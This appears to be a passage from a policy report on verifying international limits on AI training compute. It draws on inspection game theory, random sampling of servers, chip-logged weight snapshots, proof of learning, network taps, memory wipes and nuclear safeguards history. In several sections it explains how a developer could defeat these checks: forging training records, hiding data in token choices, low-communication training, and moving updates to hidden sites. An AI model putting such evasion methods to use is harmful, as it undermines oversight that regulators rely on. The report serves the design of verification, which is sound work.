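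But the announcement works only while inspections remain. In von Stengel's version, the inspected party complies until the verifier has used its last inspection, then violates in every remaining period where it has something to gain. If a treaty allowed seven visits a year and both sides kept count, a developer would have reason to wait until after the seventh to violate. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix the overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomisation device to decide when they happen. If a draw each morning decides whether inspectors come that day, the chance of a visit tomorrow never falls to zero.

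Announcing a 10% chance of an inspection deters violations, but the dates still have to stay secret. A developer that knows when inspectors are coming can comply just for the visit.

### Punishing the innocent

Announced odds of detection are of little use if the accusations that follow are unreliable. In 1979 Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that American intelligence agencies graded verification by its chance of detecting a violation, calling 90% or more "high confidence" and 10% to 50% "low". O'Neill (1991) objects in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that no such figure is adequate on its own, because a verifier could score 100% by accusing everybody.

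A developer that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply. Let *α* be the probability that the verifier accuses a compliant developer, and *F* what the accusation costs that developer. Complying is then worth −*αF* instead of zero, and the threshold rises to

*p* ≥ (*G* + *αF*)/(*G* + *L*).

If the verifier punishes after an alarm without investigating, an innocent developer loses the same 6 as a guilty one. A false-alarm probability of 5% then raises the break-even detection probability from 40% to 43%, and one of 20% raises it to 52%. If the verifier investigates before punishing, and an innocent developer loses only 1 from the investigation, a 5% false-alarm probability raises the break-even probability by half a percentage point.

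If errors are independent, the daily tests with a 1% false-alarm rate considered earlier would give a compliant developer a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If a single alarm were enough for punishment, the verifier would have to catch more than 98% of violators to make compliance worthwhile, because almost all compliant developers would be punished too and would have little to lose by cheating.

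False alarms also harm the verifier, so it has a reason to check less. Avenhaus shows that this makes violations more likely in equilibrium. Suppose the verifier values catching a violation ten times as much as avoiding a false alarm, and its test catches 70% of violations. His formula gives a 0.7% chance of a violation when the false-alarm rate is 5%, and 2.8% when it is 20%.

The verifier cannot just demand very strong evidence, because it would then miss more violations. Avenhaus again proposes announcing the policy. The verifier always tests, and it publishes the lowest false-alarm rate at which the inspected party is still better off complying. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) notes that inspectors in various international safeguards systems already tell the inspected party their procedures in advance.

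### When discovery comes later

The discussion so far has assumed that a violation that passes the first check is never caught. If samples and records are stored, the verifier can check them again later. Some athletes have been caught this way, when laboratories re-tested their old urine samples. The prospect of later discovery can deter a violation even if the first check is too weak to deter it alone.

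With the same gain of 4 and loss of 6 but a detection probability of only 30%, violating is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = +1.0, so a developer that cares only about this sum will cheat. The verifier might, however, later discover 40% of the violations it first missed and impose a penalty worth 3 today. The chance of being caught only later is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%, which lowers the value of violating by 0.28 × 3 = 0.84, to +0.16. If later discovery also takes back gains worth 2, the reduction is 0.28 × 5 = 1.4, and violating is worth −0.4.

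In general, if *r* is the chance of later discovery, *K* the later penalty and *T* the gains that discovery takes back, a violation is worth

(1 − *p*)[*G* − *r*(*K* + *T*)] − *pL*.

| | Value of violating at *p* = 30% | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| No later discovery | +1.0 | 40% |
| Later discovery with a penalty of 3 | +0.16 | 32% |
| The same, with gains of 2 taken back | −0.4 | 25% |

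The words "worth 3 today" matter because a violator discounts a delayed penalty. A penalty of 6 that arrives in eight years is worth about 3 now to someone who discounts the future at 9% a year, and 1.4 to someone who discounts it at 20%. A chief executive or a president who expects to be gone by then may discount it even more steeply. Avenhaus and Okada include this discounting in one version of their game. The penalty shrinks exponentially as detection is delayed, while the harm to the verifier grows, so the violator wants any detection to come late and the verifier wants it early.

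How much enforcers can take back after discovering a violation depends on what the violator gained. Sports authorities can't undo an athlete's moment on the podium, but they can withdraw the medal, correct the record and demand the prize money back. They can recover much of what made cheating attractive, so *T* is fairly large.

For a trained model, *T* may be close to zero, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy and the developer keeps what its staff learned and whatever they built with the model in the meantime. If nothing can be taken back, the later penalty in the example would have to be worth at least 3.6 today to deter. If the model also gave a lasting lead, so that an undetected violation was worth 6 instead of 4, the later penalty would have to be worth at least 8.6. A big enough lead might even make the violator impossible to punish, in which case the prospect of late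 discovery would not deter anyone.

Regulators could still take back some things, such as revenue from the model, a licence to operate or the chips. Later discovery therefore deters a company that wants to sell a product under its own name more than it deters a state that wants a capability it can use in secret.

When a violation benefits the violator gradually, an earlier check helps deter it even if discovery is certain in the end. Avenhaus considers a facility where an inspection at the end of each year always finds a violation, and where the violator's gain grows steadily until then. With only that inspection, the penalty must match a full year's gain to deter the violation. Adding one check during the year that never misses and raises no false alarms reduces the required penalty to half a year's gain if the violator can see when the check has taken place, and to about 37% of a year's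 gain if not. Running a forbidden service might fit this pattern, but a forbidden training run fits it less well because most of the value comes when the model is nearly finished.

### What the model takes for granted

All these thresholds depend on the violator's gain, which the verifier has to guess. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) treats the case in which one side does not know how the other values the outcomes, and mentions an earlier, ad hoc approach of maximising "excess deterrence". AI restrictions need some such margin. If the penalty is 6 and the gain could be anything from 4 to 20, the break-even detection probability ranges from 40% to 77%. A government that believed the first superintelligence would settle the contest for good might put the gain at 100, which would raise the break-even probability to 94%. If the prize is as large as the people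 most worried about a race to superintelligence believe, ordinary penalties could not outweigh it, and it would be safer to rely on stopping a training run in time than on punishing it afterwards.

The model also assumes that every detected violation is penalised. If the verifier's government acts on only half of detected violations, and the violator otherwise keeps its gain, the break-even detection probability doubles from 40% to 80%. If the government acts on fewer than 40%, even perfect detection will not deter. A national regulator can fine a company or close a data centre. Between states, the obvious sanction is to leave the agreement, but that also hurts the side that leaves, so a threat to leave over a small breach isn't very believable.

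O'Neill finds another reason why punishment may not follow. A government that installs a better system expects the other side to cheat less, so it has more reason to suspect that an alarm is an error. The check used earlier, for example, catches 70% of violations and clears 95% of compliant parties. If a government thought a violation 30% likely beforehand, an alarm from this check raises that to 86%. If a better check catches 80% of violations with the same rate of false alarms, but its deterrent effect lowers the government's prior estimate to 5%, an alarm raises that only to 46%. The government is then less sure whether a violation occurred, even though its check is better.

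O'Neill argues that the government should still prefer the better system, because reducing violations and false accusations matters more than how certain officials feel. But if the government will accuse a rival only when it is 80% sure, it will ignore the alarm. A rival that understands this has less to fear from the better system. The government could partly solve this problem by promising to respond to an alarm with something milder than an accusation, such as a demand for access.

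The model represents the developer as a single decision-maker who weighs gains against losses. Real companies contain managers who want a result, lawyers who fear a penalty and engineers who may miscount the compute in a run. Avenhaus reports that adding passengers who forget their monthly ticket makes little difference to the ticket game. Mistakes may matter more in AI, where there are few developers and an accidental breach could look deliberate.

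Developers also compete with one another, and what one gains by cheating depends on what it thinks the others are doing. In Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher (2004), *On Cheating and Whistleblowing*, two rivals compete for a prize and a controller may test them afterwards. Asking the loser first whether the winner cheated reduces both cheating and the number of tests needed, although only a loser who has cheated makes the accusation. The verifier also has to divide its effort between rivals. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* studies this with two inspected parties and checks that can miss violations. The verifier should spread its staff over both parties if each extra inspector adds less than the one before, but send everyone to one party, chosen at random, if each adds more. Concentrating staff this way might suit AI laboratories if a small team could learn very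 little and a full one could follow the work properly.

The Munich ticket checks give a small field test of the rational-actor assumption. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the actual rate of checks roughly matched the recommended rate, which is the fare divided by the fine. If passengers had behaved as the model predicts, the fines would have covered the cost, so the inspectors were catching about half as many fare dodgers as predicted.

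Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them, and that the inspectors took too little account of how often, when and for how long different passengers travel. He deliberately left morals out of the model, so another possible explanation is that many people pay because they think they should. We cannot tell from the income from fines whether dodgers were avoiding the inspectors, which would mean more cheating than the fines revealed, or passengers were honest, which would mean less cheating than the model predicted.

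One city's complaint about small fares is weak evidence for how a government or an AI company would behave. But a developer with a lot at stake would probably study its inspectors at least as closely as a Munich fare dodger did. Arms control work cited by Avenhaus recommends dividing the inspected material into groups and checking most closely the groups where a violator would gain most, because violators will concentrate there.

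## Checking declared data centres by sampling

A declared data centre usually has too many machines for inspectors to examine one by one. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with a store of thousands of uranium containers. They measure a random sample, choosing its size to give the detection probability they want.

### How many machines to check

Suppose that *d* of a data centre's *N* servers are doing forbidden work and that inspectors examine *n* servers picked at random. Any one violating server escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If the inspectors can accept a probability *β* of missing the whole violation, they set that expression equal to *β* and solve for *n*:

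*n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*)).

For 10,000 servers and a *β* of 5%, this gives:

| Servers in violation | Checks needed if every check works | Checks needed if each catches 70% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 43 |
| 100 | 295 | 422 |
| 10 | about 2,590 | about 3,700 |
| 1 | 9,500 | no number is enough |

The third column is the second divided by 0.7, the chance that a check detects a violation on the server examined. If only one server were in violation, checking all 10,000 would find it only 70% of the time. For a given share of violating servers, the size of the site hardly matters. If 1% of a million servers were in violation, 300 perfect checks would still have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

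Dividing by 0.7 again assumes the misses are independent, and a capable state could make sure they are not. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft, points out that a state could build a copy of the verifier's equipment, practise on it in secret and use only the attacks that worked reliably.

Sampling is also weak when a single violating item is enough to cause harm. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) studies how to confirm that a compressed copy of an AI model was made from the original without secret edits. A verifier that checks a random sample of the file's blocks will probably miss a single altered block, so the paper recommends recomputing the whole file where possible.

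Training above a compute cap is easier to catch, because it takes many machines or a long time. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 servers with eight H100s each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, while ten would need about nine and a half months. If inspectors drew a fresh sample of 295 servers every month, each draw would have a 74% chance of missing the ten violating servers, but the chance of every draw during the run missing them would be only about 6%. The developer therefore gains very little by using fewer servers for longer.

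The 100-server run could still start and finish between two monthly visits, so inspectors also need a record of what each server did while they were away.

### Choosing at random

These probabilities hold only if the developer cannot predict the choice. If it knows which 295 servers the inspectors will examine, it puts the forbidden work on the other 9,705, and the detection probability falls from 95% to zero. The choice therefore has to stay secret until the inspectors arrive. Predictable habits can be as damaging as leaks, because inspectors who never visit one distant hall, or never come at weekends, give the developer a safe place or time to cheat.

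The verifier does not need surprise to check written or electronic records if the developer first hands over a hash of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Handing over the hash therefore commits the developer to the record's contents without revealing them. The verifier draws its sample only afterwards, when the developer can no longer alter the records without being detected.

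*SciCheck* (2026) is a system for confirming that a scientist carried out a reported training run. The scientist divides the run into segments and, for each one, saves the model's state at the start, the data used and the weights at the end. The scientist then combines the hashes of these files into a single code and records it on a public ledger. The verifier picks segments to check using the hash of the next block added to the ledger, which nobody could have known beforehand. It reruns those segments and measures how far its results differ from the recorded ones.

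It doesn't matter if the developer knows weeks ahead that a draw is coming, because by then it can't change the record. But the verifier can sample only what the record contains, so it needs another way to catch a developer that writes false records or runs a job without recording it. Most proposals for verifying AI development address these two problems.

### Chips that log their own work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that an AI chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory. The developer would store this weight snapshot, and the firmware would keep the snapshot's hash where the developer could not alter it. The moments have to be random because otherwise the developer could swap in innocent weights just before each snapshot.

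The developer would also keep a training transcript for every model, containing the settings, the data in order of use and a series of checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a register of chip owners, compare serial numbers, read out the hashes of model weights and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the developer would have to provide the transcript of the training run that produced the weights.

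An owner with unlimited access to a chip can break its electronic protections, but most ways of doing so leave physical damage, so inspectors need to see the chips in person. A developer that did not want foreign inspectors in its building could send the sampled chips to a neutral site.

One incriminating snapshot on one chip is enough to expose a run. Shavit assumes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that has worked for 30 days has a 95% chance of holding at least one. The table gives the number of H100s that inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90% chance of detecting a run within 30 days of its end.

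| Size of run (FLOP) | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (OpenAI's GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the stock of chips and falls in proportion to the size of the run. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that detecting runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors who each check 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. By the same arithmetic, MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors.

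The calculation covers only runs that reach twice the threshold. A snapshot from the first half of such a run cannot prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped before crossing the threshold. To step in before a run crosses it, a verifier has to look for smaller runs, which takes more inspections.

Many older chips lack the security hardware the scheme needs, and Shavit notes that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use. The firmware also cannot easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips need an exemption, and the verifier can vouch only for chips that the developer has opened to monitoring.

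### Proving that the record is true

A developer could forge the training transcript it provides to explain a snapshot. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier would re-run only a few stretches between checkpoints. Jia and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 as "proof of learning", and other researchers later found ways to forge records that passed the check.

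Jia and colleagues wanted to expose a thief who claims somebody else's model without knowing its training history. Shavit's problem is harder because the forger trained the model, so it knows the true history and may be willing to use more compute on inventing a false one than the original training took. It could claim that a snapshot shows only the random numbers from which training starts, or that one long run was really many short ones. Both claims would be easy to test if every run had to start from numbers generated by a short, known seed.

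The developer could also commit to its data and settings before training begins, when it does not yet know which weights the chip will record. It then could not make up a false training history to fit a snapshot. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, because the training data come from the model's own attempts and don't exist beforehand. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning now takes up a large share of frontier training.

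Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud extended this work in 2023 with "proof of training data". A model briefly overfits to the data it has just seen, so a verifier can take a checkpoint and measure how well the model predicts the data listed for the preceding stretch of training. If the developer used that data, the model should predict it unusually well. This check takes much less computation than repeating the training, and in experiments their procedures caught every forgery known from the work on proof of learning. Good predictions on the listed data do not rule out that the developer also used other data.

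All these checks require somebody to handle the developer's weights and data. Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes. Later it brings the real files to the cluster, which re-runs the chosen stretches and reports whether they match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

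The developer would also have to store its checkpoints until the inspection, and each may take up terabytes. Shavit does not estimate the total overhead but remarks that developers would accept 1% of their training costs much more easily than 20%.

### Recording traffic and replaying samples

Chips that log their own work are of little use to a government that thinks its rival has tampered with them. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that monitoring built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They consider devices outside the chip a better way to adapt existing hardware.

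Cankaya's design uses network taps, simple devices on a data centre's cables. The taps copy the traffic, compute hashes of it and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the developer has to load the matching data into a sealed environment, which repeats the computations and reports only what both sides have agreed to disclose. Processors from different suppliers compute the hashes in parallel and check one another, so neither side has to trust a chip made by the other. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

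*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a narrower measure, a tap that covers only the links between a data centre and the outside world. The tap would make it harder to get the results of a hidden job out of the building, but it would not prevent the job itself. The developer could still try to hide the results in ordinary traffic or in the timing of messages, so the verifier also has to deal with those routes.

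Replaying a small share of the recorded work can reveal widespread cheating. If the verifier replays 0.1% of computations at random, each false one has a 99.9% chance of going undetected. The chance that all of them go undetected is 37% if there are 1,000 and about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) if there are 3,000. The replays take about 0.1% of the data centre's computing power, or 1% if the replay hardware is ten times less efficient.

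How much a developer can do with 3,000 false computations depends on how large each one can be. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to produce a 10,000-token answer, so 3,000 false answers add up to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny fraction of a 10²⁴ FLOP cap. The developer would need 500 million false answers of that size to reach the cap, and a verifier that replayed only one in ten million answers would still expect to catch about 50 of them. But if one recorded computation could be as large as 10²¹ FLOP, 3,000 of them would add up to three times the cap.

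A replay may also not match the original exactly, because the same model, given the same question, may not produce exactly the same numbers twice. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the type of chip, the software version and the other requests the chip is processing at the same time. A small difference can make the model produce a different word, which changes the rest of the answer.

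*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that removes these variations. The service fixes the type of chip, the software and the chip's clock speed for each request, and it uses arithmetic that gives the same result however many requests the chip handles together. A second run should then match the first exactly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead describes a method that allows small numerical differences. The method uses hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the recorded data, then accepts a recomputed result if the error is below a threshold.

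A tolerance leaves room for cheating, because a developer can hide a little information by choosing between words that the model gives almost equal probability. Exact matching prevents this but usually requires the same hardware as the original, so the verifier has to rely on the developer's own technology. To address this problem, Cankaya describes a method in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* in which a copy of the developer's system repeats the work in isolation, without access to the answers it is supposed to reproduce, and a device controlled by the verifier makes a second, approximate check.

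Replays could produce many false alarms. Cankaya expects verifiers to screen millions of computations a day even with sparse sampling. If honest replays failed to match once in a million times, verifiers would still get a few false alarms every day.

### Telling training from inference

A successful replay confirms that a recorded computation gives the recorded output, but not whether the computation was a training step or an answer to a customer. Running the replay on the verifier's machines lets the verifier read the program and see what it does, but puts the developer's algorithms and its customers' conversations on a rival's hardware. Running it on the developer's machines keeps these secrets safer, but the verifier can then see only how much data went in and out and how much computing took place.

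Reuter and colleagues argue in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* that those outside measurements may be enough. A data centre's work is "compartmentalized" if it splits into separate tasks, each with little input, output and computing. Inference is compartmentalized because each answer depends only on a fixed model and one conversation, and even a million tokens of conversation take up a few megabytes.

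Each step of training depends on all the steps before it, so to replay one, the verifier needs the model's current weights and the statistics the training software keeps for each weight. For a model with a trillion parameters, these take up about ten terabytes, a few million times as much as the conversation. A developer would exceed the data limit by supplying all of this as input, and would soon exceed the computing limit by recomputing it from the fixed model instead. Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass, even with training methods designed to get round the limits.

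A verifier can also limit the data flow physically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which chips are split into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text answers, but the updates that chips exchange during training would be too large. At 10 megabytes a second and one byte per parameter, sending a single full update to a trillion-parameter model takes more than a day. The method needs no access to the developer's code.

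Its weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* gives one such method as an example of an attack, because it lets each group of chips train for longer between exchanges. The paper also mentions other methods that may need even less communication.

Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because much of it consists of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses the 95% of its compute that is under verification to generate and score a model's attempts at tasks, and the other 5%, in hidden data centres, to calculate the model's updates. The declared site could pass every check as genuine inference while training continued almost as efficiently as before.

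The developer would have to keep sending new weights back to the declared site, which slow connections would delay. The verifier could also allow only approved models to run at that site, but it would then need assurance that the machines hold no others.

### Hidden work on known machines

A job that stays inside one group of chips may send nothing over the tapped cables. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for such jobs by "compute accounting", in which the verifier uses sensors such as power meters to compare the total declared work with what the chips should have been able to do. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of that capacity, little was left for a hidden job.

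Power draw is a rough guide to how much computing a chip is doing. The energy it needs for an operation varies with the number format, the clock speed and the numbers it multiplies, so a developer can run hidden work in a form that uses little power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a verifier with only a power meter, the developer's declarations and replay soon reaches a limit on how tightly it can bound hidden computing. A tighter bound requires on-site sensors that show how the chips are operating.

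A memory wipe is a more direct way to interrupt hidden work. The verifier makes the developer fill every machine's memory with prescribed values, which leaves no room for anything else, and then asks for the values at random locations. If the developer had kept 1% of the memory for its own use, 300 of these checks would have a 95% chance of exposing it. All the machines have to be full at the same time, or the developer could avoid the wipe by moving its data between them.

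The developer might also throw some values away and recompute them when asked. *Memory Wipes*, a report by the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes how a time limit prevents this. The firm assumes that an answer has to arrive within a millisecond. The processor it tested can carry out about 40,900 steps of the calculation in that time, so the firm asks only for values that would take at least 65,536 steps to recompute.

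Amodo Design first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and cleared more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It estimates from speed tests on larger hardware that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. A daily wipe would take up about 3% of the tray's working time.

Disks are the main obstacle because they are slow to fill. The drive that Amodo Design tested slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill one terabyte. The firm estimates that a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk could take more than 24 hours to fill, though writing to several drives in parallel might shorten this. A data centre could also keep its disks away from the AI chips, so that the verifier could wipe the chips and deal with the disks separately.

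### Proofs that reveal nothing

Zero-knowledge proofs would, in principle, let a developer prove what its machines did without showing anyone the weights or the data, and without a sealed room or trusted cluster. Such a proof shows the verifier mathematically that a stated program produced a stated result, and discloses nothing else. The usual objection is that the proofs take too much computing. Small experiments have found that proving one token can take about a million times as much computing as producing it.

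Random sampling makes this overhead more manageable. If a developer sets aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs that take a million times the normal compute, it can prove one token in a billion. Three billion false tokens would then have about a 5% chance of going undetected. For the model with 100 billion parameters, those tokens account for about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

But if the proof also had to cover 10,000 tokens of conversation leading up to the token, the developer could prove only one token in ten trillion, and the false tokens likely to escape detection would represent six times the cap. Specialists disagree about whether the proof needs to cover the conversation. Proof software can also contain errors that let a false statement pass, and a developer that knew of one could use it every time.

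Proving how a model was trained is more ambitious than proving how it produced a single answer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that such proofs can be practical at the scale of frontier models, and that they are commonly thought impractical because of how researchers have approached the problem so far. In the method it proposes, the developer commits to a training plan in advance, and the proof combines that plan with observations of the traffic between machines. The method covers the initial training of one common type of model. Reinforcement learning would need a different method because nobody knows the data in advance.

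### What exists so far

The methods are at very different stages of development:

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Weight snapshots logged by chips | Proposed |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Built; researchers have forged records that passed early versions |
| Proof of training data | Built; caught the forgeries known in 2023 |
| Replay of inference | Built for customers who want to check a provider's answers |
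| Network taps | Parts under test; no full pilot yet |
| Limits on data and compute per task | Proposed, with an argument for why training cannot pass |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Proposed; studied against one low-communication training method |
| Memory wipes | Built on small hardware; times for large systems are estimates |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Built for small models; proposed for frontier training |

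Network taps may be close to a first trial. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* compares the speed of several ways to hash a link's traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration at a site that does only inference. It is still unclear whether manufacturers could make enough taps and optical switches in time for an agreement.

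When these tests have included an attack, it came from researchers with limited time and money. A state would have far more of both and would keep any weakness it found secret. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get round the chip-based and external devices until much more research is done. They recommend pilot programmes and "red teaming", in which specialists are paid to defeat the system before anyone relies on it. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal and well-briefed workforce.

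Baker and colleagues would combine several methods, so that a developer would have to defeat all of them. Two checks that each catch 70% of violations would together catch 91% if their failures were unrelated. But network taps and power sensors would probably both send their data to the same kind of trusted cluster for analysis. A developer that could corrupt that kind of cluster would defeat both checks at once, so together they would catch far fewer than 91% of violations.

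## Searching for undeclared sites and projects

Inspectors cannot find an unregistered server by sampling from a register, however large the sample. Their chances of finding it by other means depend on what traces the hidden project leaves. The IAEA began searching beyond declared sites after discovering in 1991 how much of Iraq's nuclear program it had missed.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its reactor fuel. Inspectors came to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year to count it. They counted it again in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and correctly reported that none was missing. But since the early 1980s Iraq had also been working in secret to enrich uranium, mainly with calutrons, which separate isotopes with large magnets. Some of this work went on at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did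 not enter.

The IAEA had a legal right to ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it had never used it to look for an undeclared site. It had no satellite images, and governments gave it little intelligence and knew less than they thought. When the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found about twenty.

Counts like this are rare, because only a defeated country has to let inspectors go anywhere. The earlier example assumed a 5% chance that a hidden site exists. A search that finds one hidden site in ten would lower that to only 4.5% if it found nothing, and a search that finds half of them would lower it to 2.6%. A programme with many sites is easier to notice. If it had twenty sites and a verifier had an independent 10% chance of finding each, the verifier would have an 88% chance of finding at least one,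 though it could still misjudge the programme's size.

The programme was discovered because Iraq lost the war. A defector described the calutrons, satellites photographed crews moving heavy equipment, and in June 1991 inspectors chased a convoy and photographed the calutron parts it carried while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted the programme in July, about nine years after it began, but still hid a plan, begun in 1990, to quickly make one bomb from its declared reactor fuel. Inspectors learned of the plan in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

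### What the IAEA changed

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its existing safeguards agreement. The state then has to declare much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and research that uses no uranium. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually on 24 hours' notice, to check that it has left nothing out.

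The wider declaration can itself reveal violations. In 2004, soon after its protocol took effect, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. But the protocol is voluntary, and a state with something to hide can refuse it or, as Iran did in 2006 and 2021, stop applying it.

Inspectors also began to take swipe samples by wiping surfaces with a clean cotton cloth. A laboratory then checks the cloth for uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The isotope ratios in a single particle show whether the uranium is enriched and by how much. In 2003 Iran let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, only after renovating the building. The samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium.

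The particles did not establish who had enriched the uranium. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later concluded that most of them probably had come from Pakistan in that way. Iran had nevertheless concealed its own enrichment work. A trace is good evidence that material was present, but investigators still have to work out how it got there. Inspectors can also take swipe samples only from buildings they already suspect and can enter.

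Analysts don't need the state's permission to use commercial satellite images. They can compare pictures taken months apart and look for new roads, fences or excavated soil, but they may not recognise what they see. Satellites had been photographing North Korea's Yongbyon complex for years by 2010, when the North Koreans showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall there with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges.

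The IAEA decides where to look using the analysis of routes mentioned earlier. Its analysts list the steps by which a particular state could get from ore, imported fuel or spent fuel to metal for a bomb. For each step, they ask whether the state has the skills and equipment, how long it would need and what traces the work would leave. If a state makes centrifuge parts but declares no enrichment plant, the IAEA has reason to ask where the parts go. The analysis narrows the search but can't give the location of an undeclared site.

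### How long covert nuclear work stayed hidden

The table lists six well-known cases. The starting dates are approximate, and some refer to a whole programme while others refer to one building.

| Activity | Began | Exposed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | 1982 | 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector, inspections |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium separation | 1989 | 1992 | Inspectors' samples |
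| Iran's centrifuge programme | 1985 | 2002 | An exile group named the Natanz site |
| Libya's centrifuge programme | 1995 | 2003 | Spies inside the supplier network, a seized cargo |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence |

The delays range from three to seventeen years, with a median of seven. Inspectors' own measurements were decisive only in North Korea, where the undeclared work took place at a site they could visit. In the other cases, the first clue mostly came from spies, defectors or exiles.

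These six cases cannot give a detection rate, because nobody can count the programmes that remain hidden. Two hidden programmes would make the rate 75%, and six would make it 50%. The median delay is also probably too low, because the table omits programmes that are still secret. However, governments sometimes know of a site well before they announce it, so delays based on public dates can be too long.

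For AI, a delay in detection is better compared with the time it takes to collect the chips, build the site and hire the staff than with the length of a training run. A verifier has the best chance of noticing a project during that preparation, before it has produced anything. A training run may last days or months, so a seven-year delay would be far too long to catch one in progress.

### Iran since June 2025

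A verifier can also lose track of material that it has already counted. After inspectors measure a container, they seal it or point a camera at it so they don't have to measure it again at every visit. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If the seals and cameras go unchecked for too long, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement to know where the material is.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60% enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. The containers holding it were small enough to move by car. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and the inspectors left.

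Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities later in the year. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, but the UN restored its sanctions that month. In November the IAEA told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium at the bombed sites, which it had not been able to enter. Five months had passed since the attacks, and the detection deadline for this kind of material is one month. On 20 November 2025 the board demanded a full account, and Iran responded by ending the Cairo arrangement.

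The loss is worse because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. From then on, inspectors could not track how many centrifuges it made, so they could not say how many it might have for a secret plant. A register of AI chips would have the same weakness. If a government expelled inspectors for five months, they would have to find and count every chip again on their return, and the owners would have had time to move some.

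### Following chips from the factory

Like the IAEA's analysis of routes, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies ways a developer can break a compute limit: misusing monitored chips, getting new chips that never enter the monitoring system, or keeping old ones hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus mostly on misuse of monitored chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute that matters gets smaller.

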